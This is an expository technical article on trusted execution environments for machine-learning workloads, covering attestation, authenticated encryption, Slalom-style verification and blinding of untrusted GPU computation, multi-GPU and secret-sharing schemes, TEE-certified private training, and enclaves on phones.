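# Trusted execution environments for machine-learning accelerators

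## What a trusted execution environment protects

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated place to run code. The machine's owner, its operating system and its hypervisor (the program that splits one physical computer into several virtual ones) can start and stop the code, but they cannot read or alter what is inside. Most mobile phones contain a small TEE, which protects data such as the face template that unlocks the phone. Intel and AMD later built TEEs into their server processors, and the industry calls computing inside them confidential computing.

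Encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but an ordinary program has to decrypt its data to work on it, and anyone who controls the machine can then read it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, defines a TEE in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) as an environment in which outsiders cannot view or change data in use or change the code. Protecting the code matters as much as protecting the data, since an altered program could send the data out.

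### A hospital and a rented server

Suppose a hospital sends chest scans to a company whose neural network looks for tumours, and the company rents its server from a cloud provider. An attacker might want to steal the scans or the network's weights, the millions of learned numbers that the company paid to produce. The attacker might also want to alter them, and a changed weight or a swapped scan could lead to a wrong diagnosis that nobody notices.

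*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, sorts possible attackers by their position. An administrator at the cloud provider controls the hypervisor, and can use it to read or write the memory of any virtual machine or to modify a customer's software before it starts. Another customer renting part of the same server normally sees only their own share, but a bug in the hypervisor can let them reach the rest. Someone with physical access to the machine can attach equipment to the memory chips or to the wiring between components. The chip's manufacturer, or someone in its supply chain, might hold a copy of the processor's secret keys.

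Without protection, the first three need no cryptographic skill at all. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the same exposure for language models: prompts and weights sit as plaintext in the host's memory and on the links between chips. (Both work for a company in the confidential computing business, but the point is uncontroversial.)

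### Isolation and memory encryption

A TEE shrinks the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. On an ordinary cloud server, that base includes the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor. A TEE reduces this base to the processor, its firmware and the protected program.

The processor enforces this partly by checking who owns each piece of memory. AMD's white paper on its SEV-SNP technology (2020) describes a table with one entry for every 4-kilobyte page that a virtual machine may use. The entry records whether the page belongs to the hypervisor, to one particular virtual machine or to AMD's own security processor, and only the owner may write to the page. A hypervisor that tries to overwrite a scan triggers a fault. AMD aims to guarantee that a virtual machine reading its private memory gets either the value it last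 wrote there or an error.

Memory encryption means that the hypervisor can still read the hospital's pages but gets only ciphertext. The processor fetches encrypted data from the memory chips, decrypts it with a key specific to that virtual machine, computes on the plaintext inside the chip, and encrypts the result before writing it to memory. In AMD's design, the key comes from a hardware random number generator and stays in registers that software cannot read.

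### Authenticated encryption

Encryption alone does not stop an attacker from corrupting data, so data sent from the processor to another device or over the network is usually protected with authenticated encryption, which hides a message and lets the receiver detect any change to it. The common choice is AES-GCM, and most of the GPU designs in later sections depend on it.

The sender and the receiver share a secret key *K*. For each message the sender picks an initialization vector (IV), a 96-bit number that must never repeat under the same key. The cipher AES turns the key, the IV and a block counter into a stream of random-looking bits, and the sender combines these with the message by exclusive-or (⊕):

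C_i = P_i ⊕ AES_K(IV, i)

Here P_i is the i-th 16-byte block of the message and C_i its encrypted form. The sender then computes a tag of up to 128 bits by treating the encrypted blocks as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluating that polynomial at a secret point derived from *K*, and masking the result. The receiver repeats the calculation before accepting the message. If an attacker has flipped a single bit of an encrypted scan, the tags will almost certainly differ and the receiver rejects the message.

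An attacker could also record a valid message and send it again later. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how a counter defeats this attack. Both ends increase the IV by one after each message, and the receiver uses its own count instead of the one it is sent. By the time a message is replayed, the receiver's count has increased, so the message's tag fails verification.

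Repeating an IV is the classic mistake, because two messages encrypted under the same key and IV use the same stream of bits. Anyone who XORs the two ciphertexts cancels the stream and obtains the XOR of the two plaintexts, which often reveals both. Short authentication tags are the other weakness, because an attacker can guess them. NIST's *Announcement of Proposal to Revise SP 800-38D* (2023) proposes to drop support for tags shorter than 96 bits.

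Main memory on current servers does not get all of these protections. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), Intel's first TEE kept a tree of integrity checks over its protected memory, and later server designs replaced it with AES-XTS, a simpler scheme that scales to terabytes. AES-XTS has no changing counter, so the same data written twice to the same address produces the same ciphertext, which attackers have since exploited.

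### Remote attestation

These protections help the hospital only if it can verify remotely that its scans are going to a real TEE running the right program. A dishonest host could run an ordinary virtual machine and claim it is a TEE. Attestation provides the evidence in a signed hardware report. *RFC 9334*, from the internet standards body IETF, describes the process and gives a similar example of a healthcare system that refuses to send records to a machine unless the machine is known to be in a good state. The steps are roughly as follows.

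1. The host loads the company's program into memory and asks the processor to start it as a protected environment. The host is still untrusted at this point and could have loaded something else.
2. The processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of what the host actually loaded. This is the measurement.
3. The hospital sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
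4. The processor produces a report containing the measurement, the processor model, the firmware version, the random number and a public key that the protected program has just generated. It signs the report with a key that only the hardware holds.
5. The hospital, or a service acting for it, follows the chain of certificates from that signature back to the manufacturer. It then compares the measurement and the firmware version with the values it expects.
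6. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts its scans so that only the holder of the key in the report can read them.

The company can protect its weights in the same way, by storing them encrypted and releasing the decryption key only after step 5. The company holds the key back until then because, as ANSSI points out, the program is not encrypted before it starts, so the host could read any secret packed into it.

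Attestation has two limitations. First, the measurement covers only what was in memory at launch. Programs can load more code afterwards, so each piece of code has to check the next before running it. ANSSI judged in October 2025 that customers could not verify this whole chain of checks on any public cloud's confidential virtual machines, partly because the cloud provider supplies some of the early startup code. Second, a matching fingerprint identifies the program that is running but doesn't show that it is trustworthy, so somebody still has to inspect the code and confirm that it doesn't copy the hospital's scans elsewhere.

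### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single region inside one program, called an enclave. The developer puts the sensitive part of the application in the enclave, and the rest deals with the operating system and passes data in and out through a few fixed entry points. The trusted computing base is very small because it includes only the processor and the code in the enclave. However, developers have to restructure their software, and an enclave cannot use most of the services an operating system normally provides.

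A confidential virtual machine protects a whole virtual computer, including its operating system. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) both work this way. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) analyses TDX from public documents and source code. Existing applications run without changes, which is much of the reason cloud providers have adopted this approach. But the trusted computing base now contains an entire guest operating system, which was written on the assumption that the hardware beneath it could be trusted. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* (Reshetova and Bilbao) lists what a malicious host can still do to a Linux guest: supply malformed device data, a false time or poor randomness, or interrupt it at a chosen moment.

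### What the protection leaves out

A threat model lists the attackers and attacks that a design is meant to withstand, and those it leaves out. Every design here leaves out denial of service, because the host controls processor time and the power supply and can always refuse to run the hospital's job.

Most trusted execution environments do not protect against many side channels, which are leaks through timing, power use or access patterns instead of through the data itself. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives an example from cryptography. A program works through a secret number bit by bit, doing one operation for each 0 and two for each 1. The 1s take longer and draw more power, so an observer with a good enough meter can work out the number without seeing memory. The programmer can close the leak by adding a dummy operation for each 0, but the processor does not do this automatically.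 Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, considered such leaks a minor concern for neural networks because a standard network performs the same operations whatever the input. That argument is sound for an image classifier with fixed layers, but weaker for any program whose running time depends on its data.

Definitions differ on which physical attacks a TEE should stop. The Confidential Computing Consortium says a TEE should keep out people with physical access, including those who read memory chips taken from a machine or monitor its buses. It excludes long or invasive attacks such as scraping a chip open. AMD's scope is narrower. It intends SEV-SNP to protect against someone who steals the memory chips, but not someone who manipulates the memory bus while the machine runs. For TDX, Cheng and colleagues note that nothing stops a physical attacker from rolling memory back to an earlier state.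 When researchers reported an attack on SEV-SNP that needed access to the motherboard, AMD said in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* bulletin that it planned no fix because the attack fell outside its published threat model.

A TEE does not protect a program from its own flaws. If the program has a weak password or a vulnerability in its database queries, an attacker can still use it to break in. Everyone who relies on a TEE must also trust its manufacturer, because every attestation report depends on the manufacturer's keys.

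ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is a useful extra layer but does not sufficiently protect against a hostile administrator mounting targeted, active attacks. It advises customers who expect such attacks to change provider or run their own hardware. The exclusions above support this conclusion, which is harsher than the chip vendors' marketing would suggest. The hospital still benefits, because an administrator could no longer read a scan with a routine command and would need to mount a skilled attack, perhaps one that requires a visit to the data centre.

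### Why the GPU stood outside

All of the protections so far belong to the CPU, which is a poor place to run a neural network. A typical layer takes a list of *m* numbers *x*, multiplies it by a table of weights *W* with *m* rows and *n* columns, and applies a simple function σ to each of the *n* results:

y = σ(xW)

The matrix multiplication takes *m* × *n* steps, and applying σ takes only *n*. With 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that is nearly 17 million multiplications and 4,096 applications of σ. Tramèr and Boneh found that non-linear functions accounted for about 1.5% of the computation when VGG16, a well-known image classifier, ran on a single CPU thread. The rest is almost all matrix arithmetic, and the multiplications within a layer are largely independent of one another. An accelerator is a chip built to do many of these multiplications at once, most commonly a graphics processor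 (GPU).

The CPU's protected zone could not include the GPU, for three reasons. The GPU computes on plaintext in its own memory, which the CPU's encryption does not cover. Its driver, the software that issues its commands, normally runs in the host's operating system, and an SGX enclave cannot run a driver, so the untrusted host would control the GPU's work. The two chips also exchange data over PCIe, a standard connector inside the server, and Nertney and Mandakolathur note that engineers routinely use PCIe analysers, which record everything that crosses the link.

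The CPU vendors dealt with this by excluding devices. AMD treats every PCIe device as potentially malicious and colluding with the hypervisor. The first version of TDX likewise placed accelerators outside the trust boundary and barred them from a virtual machine's private memory. A confidential virtual machine could still pass data to a GPU through shared memory, but Cheng and colleagues stress that TDX does not protect shared memory at all. Encrypting the data first doesn't solve the problem, because something on the GPU's side would have to decrypt it, and a GPU without its own TEE had no way to prove that it could keep a key from the host.

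That left the CPU enclave, which in 2018 was much slower than a GPU. SGX processors set aside 128 MB of protected memory, of which applications could use about 90 MB, according to *Secure Content-Based Routing Using Intel Software Guard Extensions* (2017). VGG16 needs about 500 MB for its weights alone. When an enclave needs more protected memory than is available, the operating system has to move pages to ordinary memory and back, which slows the enclave down. Tramèr and Boneh ran MobileNet, a much smaller network designed for weak devices, at 16 images a second in an enclave and 900 a second on an NVIDIA TITAN XP GPU, which was 56 times faster but provided no security. The comparison favors the GPU a little because it set a high-end card against one thread of a desktop processor, though extra threads sped up the enclave by less than a factor of 1.5. The GPU still used at least 18 times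 less energy per image.

The enclave was slow, but it was much faster than cryptography alone. Gazelle, a system that computes on encrypted data without trusted hardware, needed 3.5 seconds to classify one small image, while the enclave could classify about 450 such images per second. Intel's later server processors removed the 128 MB limit on protected memory, but a CPU still multiplies matrices more slowly than a GPU. Tramèr and Boneh expected TEEs to remain at least ten times less efficient than the best unprotected hardware.

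## Outsourcing matrix multiplication to an untrusted GPU (from 2018)

Tramèr and Boneh expected that tenfold gap to last, so they looked for a way to do as little as possible inside an enclave. In their system, Slalom, the enclave controls the neural network's execution but sends every matrix multiplication to an ordinary GPU in the same server. The untrusted host controls that GPU and could copy the data sent there or return wrong answers, so the enclave disguises the data before sending it and checks each result.

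Outsourcing is worthwhile only if disguising the inputs and checking the results takes the enclave less work than doing the multiplication itself. General-purpose cryptographic proofs of correct computation require far too much work. Tramèr and Boneh cite earlier research that found the trusted chip would have to be more than twenty years behind the untrusted one before outsourcing with such proofs became worthwhile. Slalom's methods require much less computation because they handle only linear operations, such as matrix products and the convolutions (sliding-window multiplications) in image classifiers. They transfer over 50 MB for each image that VGG16 classifies, which is tolerable only because both chips are in the same machine.

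### From decimals to whole numbers

Neural networks normally compute with floating-point numbers, which carry small rounding errors. Slalom needs exact arithmetic, so it first quantises the network by multiplying every weight and input by 2^8 = 256 and rounding to the nearest whole number. For example, a weight of 0.7312 becomes 187. Multiplying a scaled weight by a scaled input scales the result twice, so after each layer the enclave divides by 256 and rounds again.

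All the arithmetic is then done modulo a prime, p = 2^24 − 3. Numbers wrap round at p as hours do on a clock, so −3 becomes p − 3. The prime must be larger than any value in the network, or the wrapping would corrupt the answer. It must also be below 2^24, because single-precision numbers cannot represent every whole number above that exactly. The rounding lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by at most half a percentage point. Among the image classifiers tested, VGG16 fell from 71.0% to 70.6%, and the 50-layer version of ResNet fell from 76.9% to 76.4%.

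Before any data arrives, the enclave prepares for each layer a secret random vector *s* and the product *Ws* for checking answers, and a random vector *r* and the product *rW* for hiding the input. It then handles each layer in five steps.

1. The enclave adds *r* to the layer's input *x* and sends the sum to the GPU.
2. The GPU multiplies the sum by the weights *W* and returns the result.
3. The enclave subtracts *rW*, which leaves the answer *y* that it wanted.
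4. The enclave checks *y* using *s* and *Ws*, and aborts if the check fails.
5. The enclave applies the non-linear function σ to *y*, which gives the input to the next layer.

The non-linear functions stay in the enclave because neither the disguise nor the check works on them. This adds little overhead because they are a small share of the computation.

### Checking the GPU's answer

Rusins Freivalds published the check in 1977. To test a claim that *C* is the product of two N × N matrices *A* and *B*, the verifier draws a random vector *s* and compares *Cs* with *A(Bs)*. This takes 3N² multiplications, while recomputing the product the ordinary way takes N³. The two results always agree if the claim is true and almost always differ if it is false.

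Slalom makes this cheaper still. The weights do not change while a finished network is in use, so the enclave can compute *Ws* once and keep it. When the GPU's answer *y* comes back, the enclave tests whether

y · s = x · (Ws)

If the answer is correct, *y = xW* and both sides equal *xWs*. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the test takes 8,192 multiplications, compared with nearly 17 million for the layer itself.

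Take x = (5, 6), W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and s = (1, 2). The correct answer is

y = (5×1 + 6×3, 5×2 + 6×4) = (23, 34)

The enclave has already computed Ws = (1×1 + 2×2, 3×1 + 4×2) = (5, 11). The right-hand side of the test is 5×5 + 6×11 = 91, and the left-hand side is 23×1 + 34×2 = 91. If the GPU returns (23, 35) instead, the left-hand side is 93 and the enclave stops.

Some wrong answers would pass the test. For example, (25, 33) also gives 25 + 66 = 91. A host that knew *s* could easily construct such an answer, so *s* must never leave the enclave. A host that doesn't know *s* can pass with a wrong answer only by chance. If the error is d = y − xW, the two sides of the test differ by d · s, so a wrong answer passes only if d · s = 0. At least one entry of *d*, say d_j, is not zero. Whatever the other entries of *s* are, exactly one value of s_j makes the sum zero. The enclave drew s_j at random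 from a set *S*, so the chance that it drew that value is at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the size of the set.

Repeating the test with *k* independent random vectors lowers the chance to 1/|S|^k. A host that wants to corrupt a network of *n* layers has *n* places to try, so its overall chance of success is at most

n / |S|^k

apart from a negligible term for the random number generator. Tramèr and Boneh drew from the whole numbers between −2^19 and 2^19, about a million of them, and ran the test twice. For 50 layers the bound is 50/2^40, or less than 1 in 22 billion. (A single test with a much larger set would give the same bound, but the products would then be too big for double-precision numbers to hold exactly.)

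The same secret *s* can be used for every layer and every input, since each reuse only adds to the bound. Reusing *s* also saves memory, because the enclave can check a layer with only *Ws*, which is as long as the layer's input, instead of the weights themselves. For VGG16, this cuts the enclave's storage from 550 MB to 36 MB, which fits inside SGX's protected memory.

### Hiding the input

Checking alone protects a hospital from wrong diagnoses, but the host could still read its scans. Slalom hides them by blinding, which means adding secret random numbers before the data leaves the enclave. It works because matrix multiplication is linear. If *f* stands for multiplication by *W*, then f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), and so

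f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x)

In the same example, r = (7, 9) and the arithmetic is modulo 101 to keep the numbers small. The enclave sends x + r = (12, 15). The GPU multiplies this by *W* and returns (57, 84). The enclave subtracts r*W* = (34, 50), which it has already computed, and gets (23, 34), the correct *y*.

The host sees only (12, 15), and every possible input could have produced it. For example, the input (50, 3) blinded with (63, 12) gives (113, 15), which is (12, 15) modulo 101. Since the enclave picks each *r* with equal probability, the blinded value reveals nothing about the input. This is a one-time pad, weakened only because Slalom uses a cryptographic generator to produce *r* from a short seed. Secrecy therefore depends on nobody being able to tell the generator's output from true randomness.

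### How much faster it ran

Tramèr and Boneh compared Slalom with running the whole network inside an SGX enclave, on the same desktop processor and GPU as in their MobileNet comparison. The table shows how many times more images per second Slalom processed.

| Network | Checking only | Checking and blinding |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 | 10.7 |
| MobileNet, modified | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| ResNet, 18 to 152 layers | 6.6 to 14.4 | 4.4 to 9.0 |

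The modified MobileNet leaves out some of the non-linear steps, so the enclave can check two operations at once. On the standard version, checking alone gave a 3.6-fold speed-up. MobileNet gains least because its designers had already reduced each layer to very few multiplications, which leaves little to save. The blinded ResNet figures are less certain than the rest because they come from a preliminary implementation that did all the necessary operations but without properly constructed unblinding values. That implementation was adequate for timing but not for deployment.

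Most of Slalom's speed-up on VGG16 remains without SGX's small memory limit, which the full network exceeds and Slalom doesn't. When Tramèr and Boneh repeated the test on the same processor with SGX switched off, the speed-up was still 19.5 times for checking and 8.1 times with blinding.

Even so, the unprotected GPU was more than 50 times as fast as the enclave on VGG16, and roughly five times as fast as Slalom with both protections. The GPU accounted for at most 10% of Slalom's running time. The enclave spent the rest on blinding, checking and the non-linear steps, so a faster GPU would have made almost no difference.

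### Blinding values run out

The enclave must use each blinding vector only once, as with an IV in AES-GCM. If it sent x₁ + r and later x₂ + r, the host could subtract one from the other to get x₁ − x₂, the difference between two patients' scans.

The enclave therefore needs a fresh *r* and a fresh *rW* for every layer of every image, and computing *rW* takes as much work as computing *xW*. The enclave can't outsource *rW* to the GPU either, because a host that knew *rW* could subtract it from the GPU's output and recover *xW*. For VGG16, the stored products total 13.6 million numbers per image. At four bytes each, a thousand images would need about 54 GB, which the enclave encrypts and keeps in the untrusted machine's memory or on its disk.

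Tramèr and Boneh acknowledged this. They suggested Slalom for services whose data arrives at irregular intervals and must be processed quickly. A hospital's server, for example, might compute its blinding values overnight and use them in the morning. *Goten* (Ng, Chow and colleagues, 2021) argues that this isn't true outsourcing, since the enclave spends as long on preparation as it would have spent on the job. That seems right for a service that is busy all day. A service with quiet hours still gets its answers sooner, though it saves no work overall.

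*DarKnight* (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2021) avoids the preparation by using several GPUs. To classify four images, for example, the enclave draws one random noise vector and uses secret coefficients to make five different mixtures of the images and the noise. It sends one mixture to each of five GPUs, and each GPU multiplies its mixture by *W*. Because multiplication by *W* is linear, the results are the same mixtures of *W* times each image and *W* times the noise. The enclave solves these five equations for the five unknown products and discards the noise product. The GPUs do one extra multiplication for every four useful ones. A sixth mixture gives the enclave a spare equation, and if the six equations are inconsistent, some GPU has returned a wrong result.

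Hashemi and colleagues measured this scheme at 1.45 times the speed of Slalom on VGG16, with checking included. The scheme relies on a new assumption, that the GPUs will not all pool their mixtures. A GPU that holds one mixture learns nothing, but all the GPUs together could undo the protection. Extra noise vectors let the scheme withstand collusion by some of the GPUs, but each additional colluder requires one more GPU. Hashemi and colleagues say that customers could spread the work over several regions or cloud providers. That would guard against a hacker who has broken into a few servers. If all the GPUs were in one rack, however, the scheme would not protect the hospital from its cloud provider's own administrator.

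### Weights that change

During training, the weights change after every batch of examples, so any stored *Ws* or *rW* goes out of date, and recomputing it each time would cancel the saving. Quantisation also gets harder, because the size of the weights can change greatly and a fixed scale of 256 may no longer suit them. Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem.

One response was to focus on correctness and check only some of the work. *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) had the enclave verify randomly chosen training batches, using a randomised test for the matrix products. It also clipped the updates to limit how far any single batch could push the model, which reduces what an attacker gains from an undetected bad batch. This ran 2 to 20 times faster than training entirely in a TEE.

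DarKnight trains models on private data, and its mixtures suit training because they involve no stored products. The forward pass is the same as in inference. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, is harder because each image has its own error signal and the GPUs' results can no longer be separated into an answer for each image. But training needs only the sum of the adjustments over the batch. Hashemi and colleagues chose the coefficients so that a weighted sum of the GPUs' results gives exactly that total, and the enclave never computes the individual adjustments.

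Averaged over three image classifiers, DarKnight trained 6.5 times faster than SGX alone. Without protection, its three GPUs would have trained the same networks 24 to 41 times faster. In ResNet-50, non-linear steps in the enclave took 75% of the time. The mixing also doesn't hide the weight updates, which the GPUs receive and which other researchers have shown can reveal training data. Hashemi and colleagues treat this as a side channel outside their scope, and reduce it by combining many images in each update.

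### Weights that must stay secret

Slalom and DarKnight both leave the model's weights unencrypted on the GPU. This is acceptable if the model is public or belongs to whoever runs the server, but it doesn't protect the company in the hospital example, which keeps its weights on a rented server. Blinding would protect the scan on that server, but the host could still copy the network.

*SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) addresses the opposite case, where a company installs its model on a customer's device and wants to keep the model secret from the customer. The enclave multiplies all the weights of a layer by a secret number μ before sending the layer to the GPU, then divides the result by μ. Randomly chosen layers stay in the enclave. To check the GPU, the enclave adds test inputs whose answers it already knows, and mixes them so that they look like ordinary data. Ten such tests had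 a 99.9% probability of catching tampering. Shen and colleagues tested six models, including a Transformer (the type of network behind language models), and reported delays up to 72.6% lower than when the whole model ran in the enclave.

The scaling is a much weaker disguise than blinding. Multiplying the example matrix [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by a secret 7 gives the GPU [[7, 14], [21, 28]]. An observer can still see that the second entry is twice the first, and that the whole matrix is some multiple of [[1, 2], [3, 4]]. Shen and colleagues wanted observers to learn nothing significant about the weights, but it is hard to see how a single scale factor per layer could achieve this for the layers that leave the enclave. Much of the later work on hiding weights concerns phones, where attackers have tested such disguises more seriously.

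### Two secret matrices

Language models pose a difficulty that advance preparation can't remove. Attention, their central operation, compares every word in a text with every other word. The model computes two matrices from the text, the queries *Q* and the keys *K*, with one row per word, and multiplies them to get a table of scores QKᵀ, where ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped. In an ordinary layer only the input is secret and *W* is fixed, but *Q* and *K* both depend on the user's text, so both are secret and neither exists until the text arrives.

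If the enclave blinds them with random matrices *A* and *B*, the GPU returns

(Q + A)(K + B)ᵀ = QKᵀ + QBᵀ + AKᵀ + ABᵀ

The enclave needs the first term, QKᵀ. It can compute ABᵀ in advance because A and B are random. But it can't do the same for the cross terms QBᵀ and AKᵀ, because they depend on Q and K, which are only known at run time. Each cross term takes as many multiplications as QKᵀ, so the enclave would compute two large products to avoid one.

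Freivalds' check works much better for attention than blinding does. To test a claimed table of scores *C*, the enclave compares *Cs* with *Q(Kᵀs)* for a random vector *s*, as in the original 1977 version. With 4,096 words and 64 numbers per row, that takes about 17 million multiplications, compared with more than a billion to compute the product. A version of Slalom for language models could therefore verify attention with little computation, but simple blinding could not keep the text private.

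Ng and colleagues had already dealt with the same algebra for a different reason. They wanted to train a network while hiding both the data and the weights, which also means multiplying two secrets. Their system builds on a method that Donald Beaver published in 1991. It needs two servers that each have an enclave and a GPU, and a third server with only a GPU. The enclaves share the secrets *a* and *b* and the seeds for two random masks *u* and *v*. The third server knows the masks and computes z = uv. Each of the two other GPUs receives the masked values e = a − u and f = b − v, and also one random share of *a* and of *b*, where the two shares add up to the secret. The GPUs compute

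c₀ = a₀f + eb₀

c₁ = a₁f + eb₁ − ef

and the enclaves add them up: c₀ + c₁ + z = af + eb − ef + uv = ab.

With plain numbers, let a = 5 and b = 3, with masks u = 2 and v = 4. Then z = 8, e = 3 and f = −1. We split a into 1 + 4 and b into 2 + 1. The first GPU computes 1×(−1) + 3×2 = 5 and the second computes 4×(−1) + 3×1 − 3×(−1) = 2. The total is 5 + 2 + 8 = 15, which equals a × b. The cross terms still have to be computed, but untrusted GPUs now do this using pieces that reveal nothing separately.

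Ng and colleagues trained VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG16, on small photographs 6.84 times faster than a system that used only enclaves. On a set of breast tissue images, their network reached 86% accuracy in about 47 minutes. They rescaled the numbers at every training step to cope with drifting weights, which slightly reduced accuracy. Their network did not reach 90% on the photographs within 200 passes over the data, while the enclave-only version did. The timings are partly reconstructed from separate measurements. Because Google's cloud machines had no SGX, the researchers measured the GPUs and the network there and the enclave work on a desktop.

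The same protocol would in principle handle attention, with *Q* and *K* in place of *a* and *b*, although Ng and colleagues did not try it. It would need a new triple (*u*, *v*, *z*) for every attention product and three servers whose operators do not collude, which are demanding conditions for a company that runs a chatbot from one data centre. Without the third server, the enclaves have to prepare the triples themselves, which Ng and colleagues estimated would double the running time. The protocol also does not check the GPUs' answers.

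### Checking training on older GPUs

By 2026 some GPUs had trusted execution built in, and anyone who had one seemed to have little reason to use the arrangements above for private inference. But data centres replace GPUs slowly. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, point out that widely used GPUs such as NVIDIA's V100, A100 and RTX 4090 have no TEE. In September 2026 they proposed a way to certify training on such chips, with a CPU TEE as the inspector.

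They study differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect a trained model. To provide it, a company computes a model adjustment from each training example, shrinks any that are too large (clipping), averages them and adds random noise. The noise makes the model worse, so a company that has promised a regulator differential privacy has a reason to skip it secretly, and the regulator can't easily find out. Cryptographic proofs could show whether the noise was added, but Ge and colleagues estimate that they take more than 1,000 times the computing resources of ordinary training, even for a model with 10 million weights.

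In this design, the company's own GPU does most of the computation, and a confidential virtual machine holds the master copy of the model. At each step, the GPU computes the clipped average and commits to it by sending it to the virtual machine. The virtual machine releases the seed for that step's noise only after this commitment, so the company cannot tailor its result to the noise. The virtual machine also uses a hidden random draw to decide whether to recompute the whole step, which it does with a probability of 10%. These recomputations run while training continues, and the virtual machine issues a certificate only once all of them have passed.

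This is a much looser check than Slalom's. If the company falsifies *M* steps and the virtual machine checks each with probability *p*, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − p)^M

If each step is checked with probability p = 0.1, the chance of detecting a cheat is 99.5% for 50 false steps but only 10% for one. Slalom would almost certainly catch a single wrong layer. However, Slalom relies on whole numbers and exact equality, while Ge and colleagues use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, in which an honest GPU and an honest CPU disagree slightly. They therefore have to tolerate small differences, which a cheating GPU can exploit. To limit this, they keep a running total of the differences found in checked steps and abort when it passes a limit. If one difference is unusually large, the virtual machine repeats the calculation at higher precision before deciding. The method also requires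 calibrating the limits for each combination of GPU and CPU software.

Ge and colleagues tested whether it is safe to let a few false steps through, using three attacks that steer the model towards a version trained without privacy. With 50 false steps, less than 1% of the steps in most runs, the gain was under one percentage point on every task except a small shopping dataset, where it was 2.3 points. Standard tests for whether a given record was in the training data found no extra leakage. These results are fairly reassuring about a company that only wants a better model.

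The certificate gives much weaker protection against a company that wants to expose a particular person's data. Ge and colleagues prove that in the worst case, where every false step targets one person's record, the privacy loss grows by a factor of roughly 2N√(M/T), for *N* training examples and *M* false steps out of *T*. They say this factor can reach the hundreds. With the figures from one of their runs (363,846 examples and 50 false steps out of 14,210), the formula gives about 43,000, which leaves no meaningful guarantee. They argue, probably correctly, that a company has little reason to do this, but the certificate then depends on an assumption about the company's motives as well as on the hardware.

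Ge and colleagues tested the approach by adapting small language models (versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa) on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, with an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine as the checker. Checking 10% of the steps added between 4.4% and 14.9% to the training time. Checking 15% added up to 30.2%, because the virtual machine could not keep up on the larger models. Based on a few timed steps, training entirely inside the virtual machine would have taken an estimated 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on the GPU. The overhead for a large model is unknown, because these models are tiny by the standards of 2026 and Ge and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights.

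The 8.0 to 9.2 figure is also evidence that the gap Tramèr and Boneh expected to last has narrowed. Hashemi and colleagues had found an SGX enclave 80 to 273 times slower than three GPUs at training image classifiers. The workloads are too different for a strict comparison, and Ge and colleagues gave their virtual machine 64 processors, but a CPU TEE is no longer always at least ten times slower than a GPU. The large speed-ups reported between 2018 and 2021 were measured against a kind of enclave that server processors have since improved on.

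Ge and colleagues don't hide any data from the GPU, so they avoid attention's cross terms. The company already holds the training data and is free to look at it. They mention two other systems from 2026 that check work similarly: AFTUNE, for customers who pay someone else to adapt a model, and TrustFL+, for training spread over many participants' machines. This kind of check would not help a hospital keep its scans from the GPU's owner.

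## Splitting a model between a phone's enclave and its GPU (from 2020)

If the company instead puts its tumour-finding network in an app, the scans can stay on the user's phone, but every user receives a copy of the weights. The attacker is now the phone's owner, who can replace the operating system and read all ordinary memory. *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier survey of mobile apps that found 41% of models unencrypted in the installation package. Encrypting the file protects the weights only until the app decrypts them to run the model.

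An attacker with the weights can build a surrogate, a copy that does the same job as the original (model stealing). The attacker can also work out whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in the training data (membership inference), because networks partly memorise their training examples.

The usual TEE on phones is Arm TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world that runs Android and the apps, and a secure world with its own small operating system and private memory. Phones use the secure world for small jobs such as guarding keys. On the development board that Sun and colleagues used, the secure world had 14 MB for applications, while the weights of AlexNet, an older image classifier, take 242 MB. They raised the total reserve from 16 MB to 64 MB with a few lines of configuration, but this took memory away from Android. The secure world also had no access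 to the phone's GPU, as protected accelerators in phones came later. Designers therefore had to choose which part of a network to hide.

### Which part to hide

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) hides a model's last layers in the phone's secure world. The first layers of an image classifier learn general features such as colours, while the last learn what separates one class from another, and earlier research had found that the last layers reveal the most about the training data. DarkneTZ runs the first layers in the normal world, then passes the intermediate result through shared memory to the secure world, where the remaining layers run. With only the output layer hidden, membership inference did no better than random guessing, and the phone did 3% more work. Hiding as many layers as the secure memory could hold increased the phone's work by up to 10%.

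Other designers hid some of the weights in every layer. The Magnitude scheme keeps the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values in the TEE. The newer *TensorShield* (2025) shields only the blocks of weights that its designers consider critical.

ShadowNet gives the GPU all the weights of the linear layers but scrambles them first. Each output of a layer comes from one column of the weight matrix. For column w_i, ShadowNet picks a secret number λ_i and a random mask column f_i, and gives the GPU

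ŵ_i = λ_i w_i + f_i

The GPU multiplies the input *x* by this column and gets λ_i(x · w_i) + x · f_i. The secure world then recovers the true output:

y_i = (x · ŵ_i − x · f_i) / λ_i

Computing x · f_i takes as long as computing x · w_i, so it is too slow to do in the secure world. ShadowNet sends the mask columns to the GPU too, shuffled among the other columns. Several weight columns share each mask to limit the extra work, so a layer with 64 columns becomes one with 76.

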